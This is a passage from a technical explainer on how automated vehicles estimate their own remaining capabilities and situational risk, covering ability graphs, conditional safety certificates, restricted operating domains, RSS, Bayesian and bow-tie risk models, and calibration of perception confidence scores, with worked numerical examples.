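During development, engineers draw a skill graph, in which each skill is a node linked to everything it depends on. The overall driving task is at the top, followed by behaviours that other road users can observe, then perception, planning and control, and finally the sensors and actuators. The links never form a loop, so software can work through the graph from bottom to top. Once the car is driving, the same graph is used as an ability graph, in which every node has a current performance level.

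Suppose the car with the wet lens has one camera and an electric steering motor. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that it can keep its lane only if it detects the markings at least two seconds of travel ahead. A blur check measures the image at 40% of its normal sharpness. In test drives at this level, the software detected lane markings up to 25 metres away, compared with 60 metres through a clean lens. The car can therefore keep its lane at speeds up to 12.5 metres per second, or 45 km/h.

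| Node | Depends on | Clean lens | Wet lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | – | 100% sharpness | 40% sharpness |
| Detect lane markings | Camera | up to 60 m | up to 25 m |
| Control steering | Steering motor | normal | normal |
| Keep in lane | Lane detection, steering | up to 108 km/h | up to 45 km/h |

The steering motor works perfectly throughout, but this doesn't help. Another branch of the graph covers stopping for pedestrians, which depends on the same camera and on the brakes. With a detection range of 20 metres and the wet-road braking assumed earlier, the speed limit on that branch is about 42 km/h. The car has to obey the lowest limit on any branch. If it also had a precise map and satellite positioning, it could find its lane without the camera and the lane-keeping limit would rise, but the pedestrian branch would still limit the car to about 42 km/h.

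Real thresholds can be derived from a safety requirement, as with the hard-shoulder vehicle. Nolte and colleagues translate its "safe distance" from the lane marking into at least 0.28 metres, so the steering controller may overshoot by no more than 0.28 metres. The controller relies on an estimate of where the marking is, so the perception software has to report how uncertain that estimate is. A further check has to catch false and missed markings. Each requirement gives the vehicle something to measure while it drives.

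Combining the measurements is harder. Suppose the steering overshoots by 0.15 metres and the estimate of the marking is wrong by another 0.15 in the same direction. Each error is within 0.28 metres, but together they come to 0.30, so a rule that checks only the worst node would miss the problem. An average could be worse still, because a perfect score for the steering motor could offset a very low score for a nearly blind camera. Nolte and colleagues weight each measure and record which lower-level measures went into it, so that the software doesn't treat correlated measures as independent. They say that finding meaningful measures, and models for passing them up the graph, is still a subject of research.

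One group has tried multiplying the measures together, and tested the result on public roads in Sweden. De Campos, Knauss and colleagues (2024), in *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation*, used a research car based on a Volvo XC90. They treated its driver-assistance system as a black box and estimated where it would be fit to drive. Every road condition gets a coefficient *x* between 0 and 1, and the score for a stretch of road is

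*A* = 5 × *x*<sub>1</sub> × *x*<sub>2</sub> × … × *x*<sub>*n*</sub>

Light rain has a coefficient of 0.83, which gives a score of 4.15 if everything else is perfect. Congested traffic also has a coefficient of 0.83, so the two together give 3.44. The middle of the group's three settings requires at least 3.76, so light rain alone passes but the combination fails. Heavy rain, with a coefficient of 0.75, also fails because it gives 3.75, and a roundabout scores zero in any weather.

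De Campos and colleagues chose the coefficients partly by engineering judgement and partly from data on one route, then tested the estimator on another. It correctly identified 99.6% of the cases in which the assistance was available and 97.5% of those in which it was not, though they caution that repeated corrections to the route data may have improved these results. The car had no live weather or traffic data, so they could test the weather and traffic coefficients only in simulation.

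The test also did little to measure safety. The group mainly compared the estimates with whether the assistance system reported itself available. They ruled out city streets because they considered the system unsafe there, even though a driver might be able to switch it on. Elsewhere, an estimator could match the system's reports perfectly even if the system stayed on when it should have switched off.

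### Guarantees with conditions attached

Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, use fixed guarantees instead of scores. An ordinary safety certificate covers a machine under one set of assumptions, but a ConSert contains several possible guarantees, each with its own conditions. The machine checks during operation which conditions hold. Schneider and colleagues write that safety experts or an authorised body must first examine the argument and evidence behind every guarantee.

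For the round baler that controls the tractor pulling it, Schneider and colleagues assume that manufacturers have agreed to make the baler's maker responsible for the whole combination. The maker's engineers first identify what could go wrong, such as the tractor accelerating or steering when it shouldn't. They deal with possible causes in the baler by conventional means, and turn those in the tractor, or in another company's sensor for finding the rows of cut hay, into conditions to check in the field.

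The finished certificate might set the following conditions (the numbers are again invented). If the tractor guarantees to stop unwanted acceleration and unwanted steering within half a second, and the hay sensor guarantees its readings, the baler may control both speed and steering at up to 15 km/h. If the tractor can guarantee only to stop unwanted acceleration, the baler may control the speed up to 8 km/h while the farmer steers. In all other cases the farmer drives.

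The tractor and the hay sensor first determine which guarantees they can give, and the baler then uses these to determine which of its own apply. If a sensor in the tractor's steering fails during work, the tractor withdraws its steering guarantee, and the baler slows to 8 km/h and hands the steering back. The baler's engineers don't need to know about this sensor, because each manufacturer deals only with the machines its own product directly depends on. One machine must still be in charge of the whole system, because two machines that are safe separately can be dangerous together.

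Such yes-or-no conditions are much easier to justify to an inspector than the weights in a score, but they are coarse. A tractor that needs 0.6 seconds to stop unwanted steering gets no more credit than one with no protection, unless somebody wrote a variant for it. Schneider and colleagues suggest that later versions could calculate with probabilities, though that would make them less simple. Manufacturers also need common formats for exchanging guarantees, and Schneider and colleagues consider the lack of these a significant obstacle.

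### Shrinking the operating domain

A fault can also change where and when a car may drive. Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposes that the car keep a working copy of its operational design domain (ODD) and modify it as the car's capabilities change. Colwell and colleagues call the reduced version a restricted operational domain. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a sensor failure that shortens the car's detection range. The car then can't drive everywhere it was designed to, but it may still be able to finish its trip.

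The design has four parts. Health monitors report faults, and a manager works out how far each fault restricts the domain. Another monitor compares the restricted domain with the car's actual surroundings, and a supervisor chooses a response, which may be an emergency manoeuvre. Suppose a car may normally drive by day and night at up to 100 km/h, and its designers have established that the cameras alone are good enough by day at up to 60 km/h. If the lidar fails, the car can continue on a city street at noon. But it would leave its restricted domain at dusk even if nothing else failed, so it has to plan to be parked by then.

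Colwell built a proof of concept for the university's research vehicle. Nolte and colleagues note that the design did not specify how the driving software should use the monitoring results, leaving that for later. Designers also have to decide how much ability the vehicle must keep after each fault. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that a car that must keep driving after a fault needs different remaining abilities from one that only has to come to a stop.

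Some boundaries of the ODD are easy to monitor, since a map shows the type of road and a clock shows the time. Rain is harder, because the car may have to judge it with the same sensors that rain impairs. Timing is also difficult. The international standard ISO 34503 requires a car to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre or hand over to a person when it reaches the border of its ODD. Brettin and colleagues observe that the car leaves its ODD at that same moment. A car that waits for the border may therefore carry out its manoeuvre in conditions it wasn't designed for.

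French traffic rules require more foresight. DGITM (2022), the French government's transport directorate, quotes them as saying that the system must request a handover when its own condition is no longer good enough, when its conditions of use no longer hold, or when it anticipates that its conditions of use will probably stop holding during the manoeuvre.

Advance warning matters because adapting takes time. German learner drivers are taught to keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 50 metres at 100 km/h, and people instinctively leave more when it rains. Fraunhofer's *Safety implications of transitioning through operational design domains* warns that an automated car may not always be able to adapt in this way, and that adapting may not be enough. If a wet road calls for 75 metres, a car that drives 5 km/h slower than the vehicle in front needs 18 seconds to widen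 the gap from 50 metres, and it is too close during that time.

A car that leaves its ODD can also lose the ability to stop safely. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches a construction site it can't handle and calls a remote operator, who steers it through. If the radio link fails halfway, the operator has lost control and the automated system is outside its own ODD, so neither can be relied on to stop the car safely. They propose drawing the boundary around the places where a system built only for minimal risk manoeuvres can still perform one without the link. The ability to stop safely would then have a special status in the car's self-model, because the car would have to stop before losing it.

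### Testing what still works

Passive readings leave some abilities unknown. Ten minutes of cruising on a straight road, for example, gives little evidence of how well a car's brakes would grip. According to Nolte and colleagues, Philip Koopman and two co-authors have suggested occasional "self-characterization" manoeuvres, in which the vehicle tests its remaining abilities. It might brake briefly on an empty stretch or steer slightly, and measure the response.

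If the car slows by 2 metres per second every second without slipping, such a test shows only that the road has at least enough grip for that. The stopping distance in the rain example assumes the car can slow by 5 metres per second every second. To confirm this, the car would have to brake that hard, which is uncomfortable for passengers and dangerous with another vehicle close behind. Grip can also change within a few metres, so a result from one patch of asphalt may be wrong for the next.

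### Where the account can go wrong

All these methods rely on engineers having foreseen the relevant variants. Ten components that can each be healthy, impaired or broken have 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, possible combinations, and differences in weather add more. An ability graph makes this manageable, because engineers work out only how each node depends on those directly below it. But the graph misses any dependency they leave out. If they don't link the windscreen heater to the camera behind the glass, for example, a broken heater won't lower the level of any ability until the glass fogs up.

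The measures at the nodes are also hard to validate. In the worked example, 40% sharpness meant that the car could detect lane markings up to 25 metres away. Engineers can establish this figure by driving past known markings with water on the lens. But mud could produce the same sharpness score while hiding the whole left edge of the lane. The engineers would have to repeat the tests for mud, frost, scratches and low sun, and give the car a way to tell these apart. The figure also depends on the neural network that finds the markings, and that network needs its own monitors.

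Some faults leave a sensor's readings looking normal. Czarnecki's slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, give flies splattered on a lidar and a camera that has lost its calibration as examples of changes that may happen after a car goes into service. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, the picture stays sharp and passes a blur check. But an object 60 metres away will appear about a metre to one side, enough to make a pedestrian on the road seem to be on the pavement.

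The car can discover this only by comparing the camera with something else, such as a lidar or a map. With two sources, it can detect that they disagree but not which is wrong. It can take the more cautious reading, but it will then brake for some pedestrians who are really on the pavement. The comparison fails when one cause affects both sources, as heavy rain may. A car with only cameras has fewer independent sources to compare, which makes it harder to detect glare or dust that affects all the cameras, as in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

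The monitoring software can fail too. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) describes a car that chooses its path according to the health of its subsystems. The part that makes this choice has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working at full performance despite a fault, because a car that can't choose a path can't use its fallback either. Czarnecki's design has two separate driving channels, a capable one and a minimal one, each with its own monitor, and it includes "monitoring of monitoring". Designers can't add such layers forever, so at some point they have to rely on a part simple enough to check before the car leaves the factory.

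## Estimating the risk of the current situation

In the rain example, the car's camera can see 20 metres ahead, but the car needs 26 metres to stop. The danger depends on whether somebody steps into the road, so the car also needs to estimate what is likely to happen around it.

### Features, projection and rating

Schneider and colleagues point out that every method of situation risk assessment requires choosing which features of the situation to observe, projecting them into the future under some set of assumptions, and rating the risk of the result.

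*Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects*, by Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues, applies these steps to robots that work around people. One example is a domestic robot that might put an object down on a hot cooking plate. The relevant features are the object's material, the plate's temperature and the distance between them. The robot's planner projects these forward by working out which situations its next few actions could lead to. It compares each situation with a list of "safety principles", one of which is that plastic close to intense heat is dangerous. It then rates any match by multiplying the severity of the possible accident by its probability.

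The principle about plastic is deliberately too broad, since some plastics can withstand heat, but its breadth lets it cover kitchens the engineers never saw. A hazard still gets no rating if nobody wrote a principle for it.

### Time to collision and safe distances

For road vehicles, the simplest widely used measure is time to collision. If a car travels at speed *v*<sub>r</sub>, a distance *d* behind a slower vehicle travelling at *v*<sub>f</sub>, then

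time to collision = *d* / (*v*<sub>r</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub>)

The features are the distance between two vehicles and their speeds, the projection assumes that both keep their current speed and direction, and the rating is the number of seconds until they collide. A car travelling at 50 km/h, 20 metres behind a van travelling at 30 km/h, closes the gap at 5.6 metres per second and would hit the van in 3.6 seconds.

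The same time to collision can be long enough for a car to stop at one speed and far too short at another. On the wet road from the rain example, a car doing 50 km/h that is 28 metres from a stationary lorry is two seconds from collision and can just stop. At 100 km/h, two seconds corresponds to 56 metres, but the car needs about 91 metres to stop. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) therefore varied speed and road grip as well as time to collision in 1,880 simulated emergencies at a T-junction. Evasive steering reduced the mean impact speed to 9.0 km/h, from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone, so a risk rating depends partly on how the car is assumed to respond.

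Time to collision also fails when one car follows another closely at the same speed. If both cars are travelling at 110 km/h, 5 metres apart, the closing speed is zero and the formula keeps predicting no collision until the driver in front brakes.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, covers this case by assuming that the vehicle in front may brake hard at any time. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the smallest safe gap as

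*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + ρ*a*)² / (2*b*<sub>r</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>f</sub>)

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time, *b*<sub>r</sub> is the minimum rate at which it then brakes, and *b*<sub>f</sub> is the maximum rate at which the front vehicle can brake. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front vehicle's braking distance.

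Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one behind the other. The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 5 m/s². The front car can brake at 8 m/s². The safe gap is then about 17 metres. If the obstacle ahead is stationary and the rear car doesn't accelerate before braking, the formula gives 26 metres, the same as the stopping distance in the rain example.

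If the gap is too small, the car must carry out a predefined "proper response" in time to remain safe, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains. Such rules are appealing because engineers can reason about them mathematically. Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes the aim as a set of rules with a mathematical proof that cars obeying them do not collide.

That guarantee depends on assumptions about other road users. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced RSS, points out that a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them drives into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that a car does not cause a crash, though a car that complies with RSS may still be in a crash caused by someone else. RSS also assumes that other road users will not behave in the most extreme ways, because a driver who had to allow for that could not drive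 at all.

Within those bounds, RSS assumes the worst case, so it doesn't have to predict what other road users intend. But its result is only a yes or a no, with no probability or severity, so engineers can't compare it with a limit on injuries per hour. In the example above, a 16-metre gap breaks the rule whether the van in front is on an empty road or approaching a crossing full of schoolchildren. The values are also fixed. If a car's designers chose a braking rate of 5 m/s² for wet roads, the car keeps about 6 metres more than it needs to on a dry road, where it can brake at 7 m/s².

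### Predicting what other people will do

A driver who sees a ball roll into the street slows down before any child appears. Neither time to collision nor Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can reproduce this anticipation. Schneider and colleagues call such measures insufficient for human-like risk assessment because they leave out how road users affect one another.

Their institute's first method had a similar gap. It rated collision risk with measures meant to work in any situation, so it left out lighting, weather, traffic rules and road layout. Its successor, *SINADRA* (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment, 2020), includes these factors. The paper argues that earlier methods did not use knowledge of the surroundings as people do and lacked a systematic safety argument from the design stage.

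SINADRA uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects in which each factor has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* describes the software that Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021) built. The software first identifies the type of situation, and a network then estimates what another road user intends to do. The software generates a range of possible paths from those intentions and finally rates the risk.

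Suppose a car follows a van at the same speed, and one hard stop in a hundred by the van would end in a collision. On an open road, the chance that the van brakes hard in the next few seconds is 0.2%. With a pedestrian near a crossing ahead, it is 5%. The car's camera is 80% sure that it sees such a pedestrian, so the network puts the chance of hard braking at

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 0.2% ≈ 4%

The chance of a collision is then about 4 in 10,000, twenty times what it would be on the open road. Time to collision wouldn't differ, because the gap isn't closing in either case.

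The estimate is only as accurate as the tables. If vans actually brake hard 15% of the time near an occupied crossing, the estimate is too low by a factor of nearly three, and the calculation won't reveal the error. Engineers can fill in the tables from expert judgement or from data, and they have to choose which causes to include. Reich and colleagues demonstrated their software in CARLA, a driving simulator, by estimating the risk that the vehicle in front would brake. Schneider and colleagues report that their institute has since used such models in a logistics system with several cooperating machines.

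A Bayesian network can also model the car's own perception. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, built one for a self-parking car's object detector. The network combines the operating conditions that a hazard analysis found critical with the uncertainty in the detector and its data to estimate the detector's expected performance and how much it could vary. In principle, a network that covered both the detector and the traffic could avoid counting the effect of a blurred camera twice.

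### Severity, and the length of a manoeuvre

A collision probability treats a scraped bumper and a crushed door alike. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk as expected severity. If *z* stands for the other vehicle's position, heading and speed, *p*(*z*) for how likely each combination is, and *s*(*z*) for how bad the resulting crash would be, then

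*R* = ∫ *s*(*z*) *p*(*z*) d*z*

taken over all the combinations in which the vehicles touch. Suppose a car pulling out of a side road has a 1% chance of clipping a bumper, with severity 1, and a 0.1% chance of taking a blow to the door, with severity 10. Each contributes 0.01, so the door matters as much as the bumper despite being ten times less likely.

The difficulty is computing the integral fast enough. Some earlier methods enclosed each car in a single circle, which greatly exaggerates its width, and others drew many random samples, which is slow. Tolksdorf and colleagues cover each vehicle with several overlapping circles and give every pair of circles its own severity function, so that a front-to-side crash can count for more than a front-to-rear one. The circles extend slightly beyond the bodywork, so the method tends to overestimate the collision probability. The calculation is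 fast enough for a car to use while planning its path, but it assumes that the car's own motion is known exactly and that errors in the other vehicle's position, heading and speed are unrelated.

A manoeuvre lasts several seconds, and the risks at its separate moments are hard to combine. Suppose that at each of ten moments during an overtake there is a 10% chance that the two cars overlap. Adding these chances gives 100%. If they are independent, the chance of at least one overlap is 65%. But if the cars overlap only when the other driver swerves at the start and stays there, they overlap at all ten moments or at none, and the total is 10%.

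Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, convert the overlap probability *P* at each moment into a collision rate λ = *P* / (1 − *P*). They add up this rate over the manoeuvre and take

chance of collision = 1 − e<sup>−∫λ d*t*</sup>

In 446 overtaking scenarios from a Formula One simulator, the estimates had on average 77% less error than those of five other methods, and the program ran 1,000 times a second. The conversion treats successive moments as independent, and its result would change if time were measured in a unit other than seconds. The evidence for it is therefore its performance in simulated racing, and it would need new tests on ordinary roads.

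Some ratings aren't probabilities. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) uses a "risk field" that combines physical danger with the danger a driver would perceive. In one example, its value rose as two vehicles approached each other, peaked when they collided at about three seconds, and fell as they separated. The value helps find dangerous moments in a recording, but it has no fixed relation to injuries per hour.

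### Bow-tie diagrams and ReSonAte

The methods described so far follow individual encounters over a few seconds. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often a machine would crash if it kept operating in its present condition and surroundings. This rate is closer to the quantity that a risk limit restricts, and the framework includes a maximum acceptable rate for each severity class.

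ReSonAte starts from a bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers draw during design. The knot in the middle is the "top event", when the machine loses control of a hazard. Threats that could cause it are on the left, and its possible consequences are on the right. Barriers along the connecting lines on the left stop threats from causing the top event, and those on the right stop the top event from causing harm.

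In the simulated car, the threats are pedestrians crossing the road and other vehicles in the car's path. The top event is approaching one of these at an unsafe speed. The first barrier against both threats is the neural network that steers the car from camera images, because it should slow the car in time. If it doesn't, a radar-based emergency braking system is the recovery barrier. The consequence is a collision.

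An event gets through only if every barrier in its way fails. Its rate is therefore the rate of the threat multiplied by each barrier's chance of failure:

*R*(consequence) = *R*(threat) × (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) × …

where *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the barriers' chances of success in the current conditions. If several threats lead to the same top event, their contributions add up. An invented example with two threats shows how this works:

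| | Clear day | Camera fault and rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians crossing | 2 per minute | 2 per minute |
| First barrier succeeds (pedestrians) | 90% | 60% |
| Vehicles in the way | 1 per minute | 1 per minute |
| First barrier succeeds (vehicles) | 80% | 50% |
| Losses of control | 0.4 per minute | 1.3 per minute |
| Recovery barrier succeeds | 95% | 70% |
| Collisions | 0.02 per minute | 0.39 per minute |

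On the clear day, 2 × 0.1 pedestrians and 1 × 0.2 vehicles get past the first barriers each minute, a total of 0.4 losses of control. The recovery barrier fails in 5% of these, so there are 0.02 collisions per minute. With the camera fault and rain, losses of control roughly triple and the recovery barrier fails six times as often, so collisions become nearly twenty times as frequent.

Hartsell and colleagues convert a collision rate λ into the chance of at least one collision within a time *t* using the formula 1 − e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. For one minute, this gives 2% on the clear day and about 32% in the bad conditions. The second figure is lower than the rate of 0.39 collisions per minute because some minutes would contain more than one collision.

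Multiplying the barriers' chances of failure gives the chance that they all fail only if they fail independently. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that common causes can make redundant parts fail together. ReSonAte partly accounts for this by making each barrier's chance of success depend on the conditions, so that rain can weaken two barriers at once.

That helps only while the conditions are known. Suppose the car estimates a 90% chance of the clear-day conditions and a 10% chance of the bad ones. Weighting the two collision rates gives 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.39, or 0.057 per minute. Hartsell and colleagues' general formula averages the two sides of the bow tie separately before multiplying them. It gives a lower rate, 0.49 losses of control × 0.075, or 0.037, because it ignores that the same bad conditions weaken both sides. Hartsell and colleagues avoid the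 problem in their experiments by assuming that the environmental conditions are known.

The success rates come from simulation. To measure the network's ability to cope with other vehicles, Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 scenes in which a vehicle in the way was the only threat, while the weather and faults varied. If the car loses control in *k* out of *n* scenes with a certain fault, they estimate the barrier's success rate as

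1 − (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

For example, 40 losses in 100 scenes with a blurred camera give a success rate of about 60%. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate below 100% when a barrier happens not to fail in a small sample.

The network's success depends on seven signals. Six are yes-or-no alarms for blur and blockage on the three cameras, and the seventh measures how unfamiliar the images are. The six alarms alone have 64 combinations, too many to test thoroughly in 300 scenes, so Hartsell and colleagues estimated each signal's effect separately and combined the results as if the signals were independent. This requires far less simulation, but it misses cases in which two faults together are much worse than their separate effects suggest.

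### What the tests showed

The car then drove through 46 new scenes with varying weather, excessive brightness, and blurred or blocked cameras. This produced 608 data points, each recording the estimated collision rate and the number of collisions in one simulated run. The car crashed 0.829 times a minute on average. Estimated and actual collisions rose together, but above one collision a minute the estimates tended to be too high.

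Hartsell and colleagues tested whether the changing estimates were better than a single fixed rate by calculating how probable each made the collisions that actually happened. The logarithm of this probability was −709.8 for the changing estimates and −740.7 for the fixed rate, where a value closer to zero is better. They call the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is the logarithm of the ratio, which is about 26 trillion. Averaged over the 608 runs, the changing estimates made the outcome of each run about 5% more probable. The fixed rate had an advantage in this comparison because Hartsell and colleagues set it to the true average, which nobody would know in advance.

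The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that feed it raised the time for one cycle of the car's software from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car covers 0.3 metres in the shorter time and 3 metres in the longer. Hartsell and colleagues also averaged the estimated rate over 20 readings to smooth it. In a real car with the same cycle time, that average would cover more than four seconds, or 60 metres of driving at 50 km/h. Averaging over that long is acceptable for a slow change such as worsening rain but useless when a child runs into the road.

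They also tried ReSonAte on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. When one of its six thrusters dropped to 60% efficiency, the estimated likelihood of collision rose to 0.25. The vehicle's software then redistributed the work among the thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15. Both changes are in the right direction, but a single run can't show whether the two estimates were accurate, and the large-scale checks were still under way.

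ReSonAte leaves several things for later work, including severity that changes with the situation, a margin of error for the risk estimate, and a forecast of how the risk will develop. Without that forecast, the projection step assumes that present conditions will last.

### When crashes are rare

The car in the ReSonAte test crashed every 72 seconds, so there were plenty of crashes to compare the risk estimates with. People would not allow a car like that on a road. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the crash rate of average human drivers in Michigan at 3 per million miles, or one crash in about 11,000 hours at a steady 30 miles an hour. At that rate, the expected number of crashes in the test's 608 minutes of driving would have been about 0.001, so there would almost certainly have been none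 to compare the estimates with.

The formula for barrier success has the same limitation. If a barrier never fails in 300 scenes, its estimated chance of failure is 1 in 302. For a car that meets one threat a minute and has two such barriers, ReSonAte would predict a crash about every 91,000 minutes, roughly seven times the human rate. More simulation would lower the predicted rate, but only slowly. The tests so far give little evidence about how accurate ReSonAte is where crashes are rare.

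Hartsell and colleagues recognise this and suggest steering the simulation towards rare, dangerous conditions. Liu and colleagues did so to test driving software. They first built simulated traffic in which human-like drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure. They then trained the vehicles around the tested car to make risky manoeuvres more often, and corrected the results for this. If a dangerous lane change happens 1,000 times as often as in reality, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The open-source driving system they tested, Autoware.Universe, crashed about 3 times per thousand miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate, but still only one crash in 11 hours at 30 miles an hour. Liu and colleagues measured how well the software drives, but simulated traffic like theirs could also test risk estimates at realistic crash rates.

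Rarity also makes false alarms a bigger problem. An end-to-end planner is a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a path for the car. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attached a small second network to four such planners. The second network uses the planner's internal signals and its predictions about other road users to estimate whether the planned path will bring the car within a metre of one of them.

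On recordings of real driving, between 7% and 8% of the plans were dangerous. When Xiong and colleagues set their network to catch half of these plans, between 47% and 63% of its alarms were right. For two of the planners, a simple check for overlap between the planned path and the predicted paths was right more often. But the check was far worse at finding the less obvious cases. When set to catch 70% of the dangerous plans, 11% to 19% of the check's alarms were right, compared with 37% to 43% of the network's.

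Xiong and colleagues also let the alarm stop the car in simulated scenes designed to provoke crashes. For one planner, UniAD, collisions fell from 63.9% of runs to 23.7%. The alarm works less well for objects the planner fails to detect, because it depends on the planner's own signals.

In ordinary traffic, dangerous plans should be much rarer than in either test. For UniAD on the real recordings, the alarm caught half the dangerous plans and went off wrongly for about 2.6% of the harmless ones. If 1 plan in 10,000 were dangerous and those rates stayed the same, about 1 alarm in 500 would be for a dangerous plan. A car that braked to a stop at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it.

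### Risk without probabilities

When engineers can't get trustworthy numbers for rare events, they can still record which conditions are dangerous and what leads into and out of them. *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (Gleirscher, 2017) models each cause of danger, such as bad weather or a sensor fault, with four phases: inactive, active, mitigated, or having led to an accident. "Endangerments" are actions that make matters worse, for example by activating a cause, and "mitigations" are countermeasures.

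The number of possible states grows quickly when the models are combined. With 10 causes, Gleirscher found 7,128 states that the car could reach and 51,984 transitions between them. Counting only the ways the car gets directly into danger left 112 states and 372 transitions, few enough for software to search. Engineers can then check whether every dangerous state has a way out, without knowing how likely those states are.

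*Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) develops this into a general method for building such models. Each risk factor divides the machine's possible states into a safe region, a risky region and an unlabelled one. Which failures matter depends on the situation. An airbag that fails to go off matters only in a collision. One that goes off for no reason can injure people in any car, and may also cause a crash by distracting a human driver.

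The method can rank dangers, but it can't determine whether the remaining risk is below a numerical limit. Gleirscher leaves probabilities to later refinements. Engineers also have to decide how the machine should treat unlabelled states. They can consider them all dangerous until shown to be safe, but that may leave the machine unable to do anything. Gleirscher takes the permissive approach, which treats these states as safe until engineers identify them as dangerous. Under that approach, the kangaroos that Volvo's system encountered in Australia would have counted as safe until somebody noticed the problem.

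## Deciding when to trust a learned component's output

Every estimate of situation risk starts from what the car's perception software reports. If the network that detects pedestrians misses somebody, the rest of the calculation leaves that person out. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) point out in *TRIM*, a paper on monitoring lidar detectors, that a missed object may leave no candidate detection at all, so the planning software doesn't receive a low confidence score that could make it cautious.

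Testing in advance can't remove this problem. Schneider and colleagues note that a learned component has no complete specification to test against, and that no known method yields hard evidence that it will work as intended in every situation. Tests give an average error rate, but a detector that is right on 98% of test images might be right on nearly all of those taken in dry weather and only 80% of those taken in heavy rain. Engineers therefore add an estimate of how likely the current output is to be wrong.

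The cheapest estimate comes from the network itself. A network that sorts images into classes computes a raw score *z*<sub>*k*</sub> for each class *k*, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into percentages:

*p*<sub>*k*</sub> = e<sup>*z*<sub>*k*</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>*j*</sub></sup>

Suppose a network is trained to recognize only deer, dogs and horses, and a picture of a kangaroo produces raw scores of 4, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into 84.4% deer, 11.4% dog and 4.2% horse. The percentages must add up to 100, so "none of these" is not a possible answer. Raw scores of −4, −6 and −7 would give the same percentages, because only the differences between the scores count. A high softmax score therefore means that one known class fits much better than the others, though it may still fit badly.

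### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it agrees with the actual rate of being right. Of all the detections that a calibrated network reports with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual measure of disagreement is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which is the average gap between the two:

ECE = E[ | P(correct given the confidence) − confidence | ]

Engineers estimate a network's calibration error by sorting its predictions into bins of similar confidence, then averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of predictions in each bin. Suppose a network makes 1,000 detections. It reports 600 of them with about 95% confidence, and 90% of these are right. It reports the other 400 with about 70% confidence, and 60% of these are right. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the weighted average is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 points.

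Binning can hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) constructs a case in which the binned estimate is close to zero while the true ECE is 50 percentage points. It also proves that if a network's scores vary continuously, no amount of test data can certify a low ECE without further assumptions about the data. Engineers can avoid this problem by replacing every score in a bin with the success rate they observed there. With *K* bins and *n* examples, the expected ECE is then at most √(*K*/(2*n*)), which is about 3 points for ten bins and 5,000 examples. However, the network can then report only ten levels of confidence.

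Gentler corrections, such as temperature scaling, fit a smooth curve that turns the network's scores into more accurate ones. In the example, 95% would become 90% and 70% would become 60%. The detections with the lowest scores before the correction still have the lowest scores afterwards.

A calibrated score can be useless. If one image in ten contains a pedestrian, a network that reports a 10% chance for every image is perfectly calibrated, but the car can't use its scores to distinguish images with pedestrians from those without. The network lacks ranking, the ability to give its wrong outputs higher uncertainty than its right ones. Researchers often measure ranking by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct output. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of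 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

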